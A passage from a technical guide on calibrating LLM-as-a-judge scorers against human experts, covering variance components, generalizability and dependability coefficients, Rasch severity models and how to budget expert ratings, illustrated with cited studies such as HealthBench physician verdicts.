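The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. Any source of variation can be the object, depending on the question. *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band* uses the same reviews of brain recordings to study both the recordings and the strictness of the reviewers. For an automated judge, the choice is usually between single responses and whole AI systems. If systems are the object, tasks become a facet, and differences between one system's responses count as noise.

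This choice can greatly change how good a judge appears. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models to 20 prompts. Three language models judged every response on five traits, such as guardedness (how cautious the response is) and deference. A group of 151 non-experts recruited online rated 300 of the responses.

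The correlation between judge and human ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness on single responses in that subset, and from 0.38 to 0.78 on each model's average. The judges and raters were the same in both comparisons, but each model's human average combined about 12 responses and a median of 37 ratings, so much of the random error cancelled out. The reliability of the human ratings also rose, from 0.18–0.43 on single responses to 0.31–0.62 on model averages.

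A developer who wants to know which models are more guarded can reasonably rely on the 0.78 agreement on averages. For finding individual responses that are too guarded, the relevant figure is 0.60. The corresponding figure for deference is 0.14, which makes the judge nearly useless for finding individual deferential responses. Using the agreement on averages to support decisions about single responses is a serious mistake, and an easy one, because both figures describe the same judge.

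Averaging doesn't remove a preference that affects every response. Across the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while the human ratings correlated at only 0.44. The judges seem to have relied on length much more than people did.

Comparing systems rather than individual responses also shrinks the sample. Contreras's correlation between averages rests on only 25 points, even when the judges' averages cover all 2,500 responses. In that case, the correlation with human ratings of responsiveness was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.86. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had only nine systems, which five judges compared in 4,000 contests that people had also voted on. Two judges' rankings had a rank correlation of 0.889 with the human ranking, while another's had only 0.167. Yet all five results were compatible with a model in which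 the judge's disagreements with people fell at random. A ranking of nine systems contains too little information to show whether a judge favours some of them, so the individual verdicts are worth checking too.

### How the choice of responses changes every figure

Reliability is the ratio of real differences between responses to total variation, so it depends on how much the responses differ, even when the experts' severity and inconsistency stay the same. In the running example, the expected correlation between two experts is 1.00/(1.00 + 0.80), or 0.56. If the developer removes the best and worst responses and the variance between the remaining ones falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.80), or 0.24. If the developer instead adds some excellent and some very poor responses, raising the variance to 3.00, the correlation rises to 3.00/(3.00 + 0.80), or 0.79.

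This also happens outside AI. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out that researchers can raise an intraclass correlation either by reducing measurement error or simply by scanning people whose ages differ more.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 5, the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 across all items. Within individual benchmarks, it ranged from 0.517 to 0.905 and averaged 0.72. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models' agreement with one another, which they call a "reliability illusion". When benchmarks are pooled, high agreement on the easy ones can hide low agreement on the difficult ones, and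 any difference in average score between benchmarks adds variance that has little to do with judging responses to the same task.

As in the managerial study, a low correlation doesn't always mean large errors. The lowest of those correlations, 0.517, was for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. But the models' scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.5% of the scale there, less than on any other benchmark. On STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, the correlation was 0.905 and the average difference was 10.2%. The MT-Bench scores were probably closer together, which would lower the correlation even if the errors were small.

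*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) warns that a single outlier can inflate the correlation between a judge's scores for whole systems and the experts' scores. A judge may be unable to rank five systems of similar quality, but if both it and the experts score a terrible sixth system near zero, the correlation can still be close to 1. Counting how often the judge picks the better of two systems is less sensitive to outliers.

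The responses in a calibration set should therefore resemble the ones the judge will score in use. If the judge will choose the best of several answers to the same prompt, its agreement with experts should be measured by comparing answers within each prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains that a judge can be poor at ranking the answers to any one prompt and still agree well with the reference scores overall, because some prompts produce better answers than others.

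Including extra responses from the extremes can be useful, for example to make sure the experts see enough dangerous ones. Contreras chose the 300 responses for human rating partly to cover the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores, and notes that this widened the range and helped raise the agreement figures. A developer who does the same can weight the responses back to their normal proportions before calculating agreement. Either way, it helps to report the standard deviation of the experts' scores and the judge's average error in scale points alongside any correlation.

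### Choosing the rating scale

Li and colleagues designed their study mainly to compare scales. Raters scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could use fractions on all three. Across all items, agreement between humans and models was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The 0–5 scale gave the highest agreement on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–10 was best on MT-Bench and 0–100 on STS-B.

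This is fairly weak evidence for 0–5 in particular. The difference between 0.853 and 0.840 is small, and it is hard to see why 0–10 should be worse than both a shorter and a longer scale. Li and colleagues also tested two of the models at different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. Gemini's agreement with the human scores on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.704 and 0.784, a larger difference than the gap between any two scales in the main result, though Li and colleagues concluded that temperature made little difference.

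A judge's scores on different scales are not interchangeable. On MT-Bench, the intraclass correlation between one model's scores on the three scales, after conversion to a common range, averaged 0.74 across the six models. For Mistral 7B, the smallest model, it was 0.48. Experts and judge should therefore use the same scale with the same descriptions of each level, and changing the scale means validating the judge again.

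Very coarse scales lose information. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), forecasters rated one another's reasoning on a five-point scale, and the average correlation between raters was 0.33. It fell to 0.26 when the points were merged into three categories and to 0.15 with two. Cohen's kappa also fell, from 0.24 to 0.12. People might agree more when asked a yes-or-no question directly than these merged ratings suggest, but a developer can merge five-point ratings later and can't recover them from yes-or-no answers. Having at least five points also makes it easier to justify treating the scores as ordinary numbers, as most variance calculations do, although Stanford AIMS Lab adds that the levels should be about evenly spaced. If the decision is pass or fail, the experts can give that verdict as well as a score.

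### A layout for a practical calibration set

Suppose a developer has six experts and wants a judge to compare four AI systems. Each system attempts the same 30 tasks, which gives 120 responses. The developer keeps two experts out of the calibration. The other four form six possible pairs, and the developer randomly divides the 30 tasks among these pairs, five to each. Both experts in a pair rate all four systems' responses to their tasks. Each expert rates 60 responses, for a total of 240 ratings instead of the 480 needed if all four experts rated every response. These numbers are only illustrative, since the right panel size depends on the variance components.

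The developer should assign tasks to experts at random, because experts who choose their own may pick the ones they find easy, which makes an expert's severity hard to separate from the difficulty of the tasks. If the same two experts rate all four responses to a task, their severity cancels when the developer compares the systems. The order of the responses should also be random, and the experts should not see which system wrote each response or what score the judge gave it.

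Every rating needs a record of who gave it, when, and the score on each criterion. If privacy is a concern, a code can replace the expert's name, as long as each expert keeps the same code throughout. The experts rate alone before any discussion, and any revised scores go in a separate column.

A few weeks later, each expert rates 15 of their responses again without seeing the earlier scores. This adds 60 ratings and lets the developer divide the remainder into stable disagreement and inconsistency. The 15 should be chosen at random, because repeating only the responses the experts disagreed on may make them look less consistent than they are. A few other responses can serve as anchors, which the experts and the judge score again at intervals to detect drift.

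The two remaining experts rate 40 new responses from ten tasks that were not used to adjust the judge. A judge tuned to A, B, C and D may have learned preferences that those four share, such as a dislike of long answers, and testing it against the same experts' ratings of new responses would not reveal this. If the experts are a fixed facet, as with the permanent examination board, the developer has no reason to hold any of them out and can test the judge on new responses that the whole board has marked.

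## Estimating how much each source contributes

After the experts finish rating, the developer can estimate how much of the variance in their scores comes from each source. This step is called a G study in generalizability theory, and its results are the variance components. Lee Cronbach and colleagues described the method in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan gives formulas for many layouts in *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

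### The model and its estimators

When every expert rates every response once, the G study treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

Xᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is expert j's rating of response i, and μ is the overall mean. The response effect rᵢ is the response's universe score minus μ. The expert effect sⱼ is how far expert j's ratings generally fall above or below the average expert's, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. The model assumes that the responses and experts are random draws from larger populations and that rᵢ, sⱼ and eᵢⱼ are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings.

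Nobody observes these parts directly, but the averages contain information about them. In the running example, a response's average over the four experts combines its own effect, the panel's average severity and the mean of four remainders. The panel's average severity is the same for every response, so it adds nothing to the variance of the response averages, which is σ²(response) + σ²(remainder)/4. By the same reasoning, the variance of the experts' averages over 100 responses is σ²(severity) + σ²(remainder)/100.

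The usual calculation multiplies each of these variances by the number of ratings in each average. The result is a mean square. For n responses and m experts:

| Mean square | How to calculate it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | m × variance of the responses' averages | σ²(remainder) + m × σ²(response) |
| Experts | n × variance of the experts' averages | σ²(remainder) + n × σ²(severity) |
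| Remainder | Sum of squared remainders ÷ (n − 1)(m − 1) | σ²(remainder) |

To calculate the remainder of a single rating, the developer subtracts the response's average and the expert's average, then adds back the overall mean. Setting each mean square equal to its expected value and solving gives the estimators:

σ²(response) = (mean square for responses − mean square for remainder) / m

σ²(severity) = (mean square for experts − mean square for remainder) / n

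σ²(remainder) = mean square for remainder

According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the method of moments requires the least computation of the ways to estimate how much each source contributes, but it is also the least precise because it uses only a few summaries of the data.

### The running example

Suppose the four experts' average ratings are 2.98, 3.34, 3.62 and 4.06, with an overall mean of 3.50. The variance of these averages is 0.208, and multiplying it by the number of responses, 100, gives a mean square of 20.80 for experts. The variance of the 100 responses' averages is 1.20, and multiplying it by the number of experts, 4, gives a mean square of 4.80 for responses. The mean square for the remainder is 0.80.

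The response component is (4.80 − 0.80)/4 = 1.00, the severity component is (20.80 − 0.80)/100 = 0.20, and the remainder is 0.80. Of the total variance of 2.00, 50% comes from real differences between responses, 10% from severity and 40% from the remainder. The experts have the largest mean square but the smallest component, so mean squares alone are a poor guide to how much each source contributes.

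The remainder is the part of a rating that the model does not explain. For example, the strictest expert scores 0.52 below the overall mean, so if a response averages 4.25 across the panel, the model predicts a rating of 3.73 from this expert. If the expert gives it a 3, general severity explains the drop from 4.25 to 3.73, and the remainder is −0.73.

### Why four experts are too few to measure severity

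These estimates differ greatly in precision. If the expert effects follow a normal distribution, then 3 × 20.80, or 62.4, divided by the expected mean square follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of experts. This ratio falls between 0.216 and 9.35 in 95% of samples. The 95% interval for the expected mean square is therefore 62.4/9.35 to 62.4/0.216, or 6.7 to 289. Subtracting the remainder of 0.80 and dividing by 100 gives an interval of about 0.06 to 2.9 for the severity component.

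| Component | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1.00 | 0.73 to 1.42 |
| Severity | 0.20 | 0.06 to 2.9 |
| Remainder | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.95 |

The intervals for responses and severity treat the remainder as known, which is a reasonable shortcut because its estimate has 297 degrees of freedom.

At the low end of the severity interval, experts in the wider profession typically differ from the average by about a quarter of a point. At the high end, they typically differ by 1.7 points, which is much larger than the differences between responses. Collecting more responses would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from 0.06 to 2.8 with 1,000 responses and the same components. Having ten experts rate the original 100 responses would narrow it to between 0.09 and 0.69.

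The developer knows the severity of these four experts fairly well. The remainder contributes a standard error of only about 0.09 to each expert's average, so the gap of 1.08 points between the strictest and the most lenient is real. Four experts are too few to show how a fifth would score, but that hardly matters if the four are the permanent members of an examination board.

### Splitting the remainder with a second occasion

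To divide the remainder of 0.80 into stable disagreement and inconsistency, the developer asks the same four experts to rate the same 100 responses again. The inconsistency component is half the average squared difference between an expert's two ratings of a response, because both ratings contribute error to the difference. If that average is 0.60, inconsistency is 0.30 and stable disagreement is the other 0.50. An expert who has become stricter overall would inflate the average, so the developer should subtract each expert's average change from that expert's differences before squaring them.

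The correlations show the same split. An expert's two sets of ratings correlate at (1.00 + 0.50)/(1.00 + 0.50 + 0.30), or 0.83, while the ratings of two different experts correlate at only 0.56.

Averaging an expert's two ratings cuts inconsistency from 0.30 to 0.15 but doesn't change the 0.50 from stable disagreement. Shorter sessions or clearer descriptions of the score levels may make the ratings themselves more consistent. To understand stable disagreement, the experts can discuss the responses they scored far apart on both occasions. If the cause is professional judgment rather than an ambiguous rubric, the developer needs either more experts, so that individual views average out, or a judge that reports the range of opinion.

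Repeating all 400 ratings would take a lot of the experts' time. If each expert repeats 15, as in the layout suggested earlier, the 60 pairs of ratings would give a range of about 0.22 to 0.44 for inconsistency. If the repeats come too soon, experts who remember their first scores will look more consistent than they are.

A full analysis would also estimate how the average score changes between occasions and how this change varies by expert and by response. Responses and experts alone give three components, adding occasions raises the number to seven, and one more facet raises it to 15. With few experts and occasions, many of those estimates would be too imprecise to use.

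### Negative estimates and incomplete data

The estimate of a variance can be negative even though the variance itself can't. If the mean square for experts had been 0.50, the severity estimate would have been (0.50 − 0.80)/100, or −0.003. Negative estimates are common when the true component is close to zero. If experts did not differ in severity at all, a panel of four would produce a negative estimate about 61% of the time.

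Researchers conventionally replace a negative estimate with zero, a practice that goes back to Cronbach and colleagues and to Brennan. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows this convention. The zero doesn't show that the experts are equally severe. In the example with a mean square of 0.50, the 95% interval would still reach 0.06. A negative estimate can also mean that the model is wrong. If a manager told every expert to aim for an average of 3.5, their averages would be more alike than independent raters' averages could be, and the G study would not show any differences in their severity.

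The formulas above also require every expert to rate every response. With overlapping pairs of experts, some responses get two strict experts and others two lenient ones, so severity affects the responses' averages. The standard solution is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the components that make the observed ratings most probable, while allowing for the overall mean being estimated from the same data. Dividing by n − 1 in an ordinary sample variance makes the same allowance. When every expert has rated every response, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares unless one of the mean-square estimates is negative, because REML doesn't go below zero.

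In lme4, a free package for the statistical language R, the model takes one line, `score ~ 1 + (1 | response) + (1 | expert)`. Missing ratings do little harm if the developer assigned the ratings at random, but they can badly distort the estimates if experts skipped the responses they found hardest, because they would probably have disagreed most on those.

### Binary and ordinal ratings

Pass-or-fail verdicts vary by chance even when the experts share one standard. If every expert has the same 80% chance of passing a response, the verdicts on it have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The developer can still code the verdicts as 0 and 1 and apply the usual formulas to get valid variance components, with this noise included in the remainder. If each expert judges each response only once, the developer can't separate this noise from stable disagreement.

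Components calculated this way depend on the overall pass rate. The log-odds of a pass are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a fail. Suppose one expert's log-odds of passing any given response are 1 higher than another's. This difference raises the chance of a pass from 50% to 73% on a borderline response, but only from 95% to 98% on a strong one. The same two experts therefore appear to differ less on a set of mostly good responses. A logistic version of the model avoids this by adding the response and expert effects on the log-odds scale. On that scale the noise in a single verdict always has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so the logistic model's components are not comparable with those from 0-and-1 scores.

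For ordered categories, the alternative to treating the levels as ordinary numbers is a threshold model, in which each response has an underlying quality η on a continuous scale and a score of at least k becomes likely once η passes a threshold τₖ:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η − τₖ))

The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the step from "poor" to "fair" can be larger than the step from "fair" to "good". Giving each expert separate thresholds also makes it possible to distinguish an expert who is severe across the whole scale from one who only avoids giving a 5, but it requires far more ratings per expert.

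### Human and AI essay raters

In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao compared the components for human raters with those for language models. Thirty university students of Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained raters and seven language models scored all 120 essays from 0 to 6. The models included ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Because the object of measurement was the student, differences in a student's performance across tasks add further components.

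| Component of the overall score | Humans, stories | AI, stories | Humans, emails | AI, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Rater severity | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0.297 | 0.433 |
| Student × rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task × rater | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

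The models disagreed much more than the humans about which students wrote better, even though they differed less in average severity. The student × rater component and the remainder total 0.127 for humans and 0.405 for AI on the stories, and 0.142 and 0.417 on the emails. Adding a constant to a model's scores would not reduce these components. The models also differed in how severely they marked particular tasks, especially the emails.

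The student × task component was large for the emails under both kinds of rater. A student who wrote one good reply did not necessarily write another, so a test of email writing needs several tasks no matter how well the raters agree.

The comparison is less reliable for severity than for the other components because the study had only two human raters. That leaves one degree of freedom, so the upper end of a 95% interval is roughly a thousand times the estimate, far beyond what a scale from 0 to 6 allows. Four of the seven models also came from OpenAI, so they are hardly independent draws from all possible judges. Song and colleagues replaced negative estimates with zero, so the zeros in the table may reflect small samples. Differences in severity between models can be much larger on other tasks. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) reports that when seven models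 scored company earnings calls, systematic differences between the models accounted for 33.4% of the variance on average.

### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. To validate its automated grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether AI responses met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians on 34 criteria, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. They define a case as one response to one conversation, checked against one criterion. Of the 29,511 cases, 94.1% had exactly two graders. They coded each verdict as 1 for met and 0 for not met, and used REML because so few of the physicians graded each case.

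| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criteria | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians differed little in overall severity. Their variance component was 0.0043, which means that a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks about 6.6 percentage points more cases as met. Because it is based on 186 physicians, this estimate is much more reliable than one from a panel of four. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes changed the overall disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

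Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as a mixture of "pattern noise" and "occasion noise", terms from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues that correspond to stable disagreement and inconsistency. This interpretation overstates the disagreement because the model has no term for the case itself, so the residual also contains real differences between cases. For example, if both physicians agree that one response meets a criterion and another fails it, that difference goes into the residual.

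The residual can be roughly corrected using the rate at which physicians disagree. About 22% of pairs of physicians who graded the same case gave different verdicts. With verdicts coded 0 and 1, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. This share covers all disagreement between physicians, including differences in how strictly they grade. The other 39% comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree. The criteria account for at most 15.8% of the total, so at least 23 percentage points of the 81.8% residual come from these differences between cases rather than from disagreement.

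Severity may also matter more on particular criteria than overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applied each criterion, it absorbed about half of the variance previously attributed to the criteria. In another set of models, they added labels for each criterion's topic and type. The residual's share of the variance rose from 81.8% to 87.6% because the other components shrank while its absolute size hardly changed. A G study should therefore report the variances as well as the percentages.

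No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate stable disagreement between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own grading. The paper suggests that inconsistency could be 20–40% of the residual, citing a study in which pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline abnormality of breast tissue. That range is a guess based on a different task, but it shows why having physicians grade even a few cases twice would be valuable.

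There is better evidence that missing or ambiguous information in the conversation causes some of the disagreement. For part of the data, a separate group of physicians had labelled the source of any uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, 13.4% of cases in which the medical question itself was unsettled, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Benchmark designers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by supplying missing details such as a patient's age or medication, but this would probably not remove most of it, since the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

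### Many-facet Rasch measurement

A G study estimates how much experts vary in severity, but its main results don't include the severity of any particular expert. Many-facet Rasch measurement, which the psychometrician John Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates a severity for each one. Thomas Eckes explains the method in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Its basic equation gives the log-odds that a response receives a score of k rather than k − 1:

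ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the response, β the difficulty of the criterion, α the severity of the rater and τₖ the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below. All four are measured in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose the right-hand side equals 1 for an average rater (α = 0) when k is 4. The odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are then e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. For a rater one logit more severe, the odds are even.

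Eckes applied the model to essays from a test of German as a foreign language, which 18 trained raters had scored on a four-level scale. The raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range in the examinees' proficiency. Raters had marked different essays, so their raw averages were misleading. After adjustment for the essays each had received, Rater 15 averaged 3.32 and Rater 10 averaged 3.94, so Rater 15 was stricter by more than half a level. Their raw averages, 3.58 and 3.48, had made Rater 10 look stricter.

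The method also gives each rater a fit statistic, which compares the size of their unexpected ratings with what the model predicts. A value near 1 is normal, and a common rule is to accept values from 0.5 to 1.5. Rater 16 was the strictest of the 18 but had a value of 0.93, so adjusting for severity would correct most of the problem. Rater 15's value of 1.39 is within the accepted range but suggests less predictable ratings. A single variance component for the whole panel would not distinguish these two raters.

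Like any comparison of severity, these adjustments depend on links between the raters. In Eckes's data, one rater marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' batches. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three unconnected groups.

The model also assumes that the ratings reflect a single underlying quality. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues fitted it to safety ratings of 100 chatbot conversations, using five raters and six questions on topics such as bias and misinformation. The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, so the odds of choosing a higher category over the one below differed by a factor of about 12 between the most and least severe raters. Higher scores meant more harm, so the most "severe" rater reported the least harm. The six questions did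 not measure one common quality, however, so a single severity for each rater is hard to interpret.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) write in *Rating the Raters* that when data don't fit a Rasch model, the analyst should question the raters or the rubric instead of adding terms to the model, as is usual in statistical modelling. They used Rasch measurement to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. They fixed each comment's score and each question's difficulty at the values from human ratings so that they could measure the models' severity on the human scale. In a separate analysis of the models' ratings alone, the models agreed well about whether comments called for violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But agreement figures alone would not have shown that the thresholds between the answer options were out of order, which meant that a higher option did not reliably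 indicate a more hateful comment.

The standard model also treats a rater's severity as constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that severity may vary with the person or response being rated, or with the order of rating, and extends the model to address such limits. In the running example, the standard model corrects for the 0.20 that a G study attributes to severity but leaves the 0.50 of stable disagreement as misfit.

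Rasch measurement is therefore most useful when different experts have rated different responses, their severity varies a lot, and individual scores matter. It also helps a developer find which experts need retraining. *Not Just Generalizability* recommends it for similar reasons in classroom observation, where it can correct teachers' scores for the severity of their observers. It would add little in the running example, because all four experts rated every response. It would not help much with HealthBench either, unless the experts' severity varied by criterion.

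A G study is the better choice when the developer wants to know which source of error is largest or how a different panel would perform. A developer can also use both methods, as Li, Pan and Wang (2021) did in *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* with ratings of 78 candidates for managerial jobs. A developer with sparse data shouldn't rely heavily on either, because relatively little research has examined how well different methods reveal rater effects when each response has only a few raters (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023). The REML model can also estimate each expert's severity from incomplete data. If the score levels are roughly evenly spaced, it provides much of the same correction as a Rasch analysis, which then mainly adds thresholds and fit statistics.

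## Deciding how many experts and responses are needed

The variance components from a G study describe a single rating by a single expert. A decision (D) study uses them to predict the reliability of other designs, such as a panel of eight experts, before anyone collects more ratings. Averaging the ratings of m experts divides the severity component and the remainder by m but leaves the response component unchanged.

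### Two reliability coefficients

The generalizability coefficient is the reliability of scores used to compare responses. The dependability coefficient is the reliability of scores used at face value, so it also counts differences in severity as error:

generalizability = σ²(response) / [σ²(response) + σ²(remainder)/m]

dependability = σ²(response) / [σ²(response) + (σ²(severity) + σ²(remainder))/m]

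In the running example, the components are 1.00 for responses, 0.20 for severity and 0.80 for the remainder.

| Experts | Generalizability | Dependability | Typical error at face value, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

To find the panel size for a given target, the developer solves for m:

m = target/(1 − target) × error variance of one rating / σ²(response)

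The error variance of one rating is 0.80 for generalizability and 1.00 for dependability. Reaching a coefficient of 0.8 therefore takes 3.2 experts for generalizability and 4 for dependability, so a panel of four is enough for both. Reaching 0.9 takes eight experts (7.2 rounded up) for generalizability and nine for dependability.

Raising the target by the same amount takes proportionally more ratings when the target is already high. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, calculates that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more ratings, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. The common target of 0.8 means that the typical error is half the standard deviation of the universe scores. In the running example, the responses themselves typically differ from the average by one point, so the typical error is half a point. Whether that is tolerable depends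 on the decision.

The number of experts needed also depends on whether the target is a reliability or a correlation. *Improving the design of epidemiology studies that use biomonitoring for exposure assessment* gives a version of the same formula whose target is the correlation between the measured average and the true one. Reliability is the square of that correlation. A developer who wants the panel's average to correlate at 0.9 with the universe score therefore needs a reliability of 0.81, which takes four experts rather than the eight needed for a reliability of 0.9.

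### Ranking responses or applying a pass mark

If the same four experts rate every response and the developer wants the best ten, the experts' severity doesn't change the order, so generalizability is the right coefficient. If the developer releases every response that averages at least 3, a strict panel will block more responses than a lenient one, so dependability is the right coefficient.

With the overlapping pairs described earlier, severity does affect the order. Unless the developer adjusts for it, the reliability for ranking is 0.67 instead of 0.71.

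Decisions also get easier when the pass mark is far from most of the scores. Brennan gives a version of dependability for a particular pass mark λ:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(response) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(response) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)]

Here μ is the mean score and σ²(Δ) is the error variance at face value, which is 0.25 for four experts. With the pass mark at the mean, Φ(λ) equals the ordinary dependability coefficient, 0.80. With the pass mark one point below the mean, it rises to 2.00/2.25, or 0.89, because fewer responses are near the pass mark. Those that are near it are still just as likely to be misclassified. If errors are normally distributed, a response that deserves to pass by half a point will fail about 16% of the time with four randomly chosen experts and 31% of the time with one.

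The accuracy of these projections depends on the accuracy of the estimated components. In the running example, the severity estimate came from only four experts, so its 95% interval ran from 0.06 to 2.9. Across that interval, with the other components held at their estimates, the dependability of a four-expert panel could range from 0.82 down to 0.52, and reaching 0.9 could take from 8 to 34 experts. The generalizability of a four-expert panel is much more certain, at roughly 0.77 to 0.88. A developer who plans to use a pass mark should probably recruit a few more experts for a small pilot before trusting the figure of nine.

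### Dividing a budget of 400 ratings

A developer validating a judge needs a precise estimate of how well it tracks the universe scores across many responses. Noise in individual ratings matters less for this purpose, so the developer may not need reliable scores for each response.

Suppose the budget is 400 ratings and the judge's correlation with the universe score is 0.77 (0.767 before rounding). Suppose also that the developer has removed differences in severity and knows the reliability of the ratings. Noise lowers the observed correlation, r, and dividing r by the square root of the reliability, R, corrects for this, as the next section explains. With n responses, the standard error of the corrected correlation is approximately

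(1 − r²) / √(nR)

| Responses | Ratings of each | Reliability | Expected r | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.069 |

The most precise design has the least reliable ratings because rating a new response improves precision slightly more than rating the same response again. A second rating reduces the noise in one data point, while a new response adds a data point. Eight ratings each make the scores for the 50 responses highly reliable, but 50 responses are too few to show how the judge behaves.

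Single ratings are still not enough on their own because they can't be used to estimate the reliability, which the table assumes is known. After adjusting for severity, the ratings have a variance of 1.80, but the data don't show how much of that comes from differences between responses. An observed correlation of 0.57 would mean a true correlation of 0.57 if the ratings had no noise, 0.77 if their reliability were 0.56, and 0.90 if it were 0.40. Collecting more single ratings would make the 0.57 more precise, but the reliability would still be unknown.

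### A mixed design

The solution is to have several experts rate some of the responses and one expert rate the rest. If all four experts rate k responses, 400 − 4k ratings are left for responses rated once. The set then contains 400 − 3k responses, three fewer for each response that all four experts rate. The table gives approximate standard errors when the developer estimates everything, including the reliability, from the same 400 ratings by maximum likelihood, assuming normally distributed scores.

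| Responses with four ratings | Responses with one rating | Total responses | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | No estimate possible |
| 10 | 360 | 370 | 0.077 |
| 25 | 300 | 325 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 200 | 250 | 0.049 |
| 75 | 100 | 175 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.052 |

The last row is slightly better than the 0.056 in the earlier table for the same 100 responses, even though the developer now knows less. If the sample happens to contain an unusually wide range of quality, the observed correlation and the estimated reliability both rise, so dividing one by the other cancels part of the error.

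Having every expert rate the same 50 responses is a sensible choice. Each expert also rates another 50 alone, so each still does 100 ratings, as in the original example, but the set grows from 100 responses to 250. Rating 200 responses twice each would be about as precise, with a standard error of 0.046, but the mixed design covers more responses and shows how the whole panel divides on 50 of them. Seeing that division matters if the judge is supposed to match the distribution of opinion. As with repeated ratings, the developer should choose the 50 at random.

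Epidemiologists face the same problem when a single blood pressure reading stands in for a person's usual level. *Reflection on modern methods* describes measuring everyone once and a subsample twice, and warns that remeasuring too few people leaves the correction imprecise. Collecting more ratings of each response in the subset does little to reduce the number of responses needed. In an example in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, a study planned around a reliability of 0.9 needs 43, 67 or 133 subjects with three measurements each, depending on how strict the criterion for precision is. With four measurements each, it needs 37, 59 or 115 subjects, but the total number of measurements rises, from 129 to 148 under the loosest criterion.

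A developer could also take the reliability from an earlier study and spend the whole budget on collecting one rating per response. This works only if the new responses vary as much as the old ones did, and the new confidence interval should still account for the uncertainty in the old estimate. *Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation* explains how to combine the estimates from the two studies when their sample sizes differ.

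### When many ratings of each response are worth it

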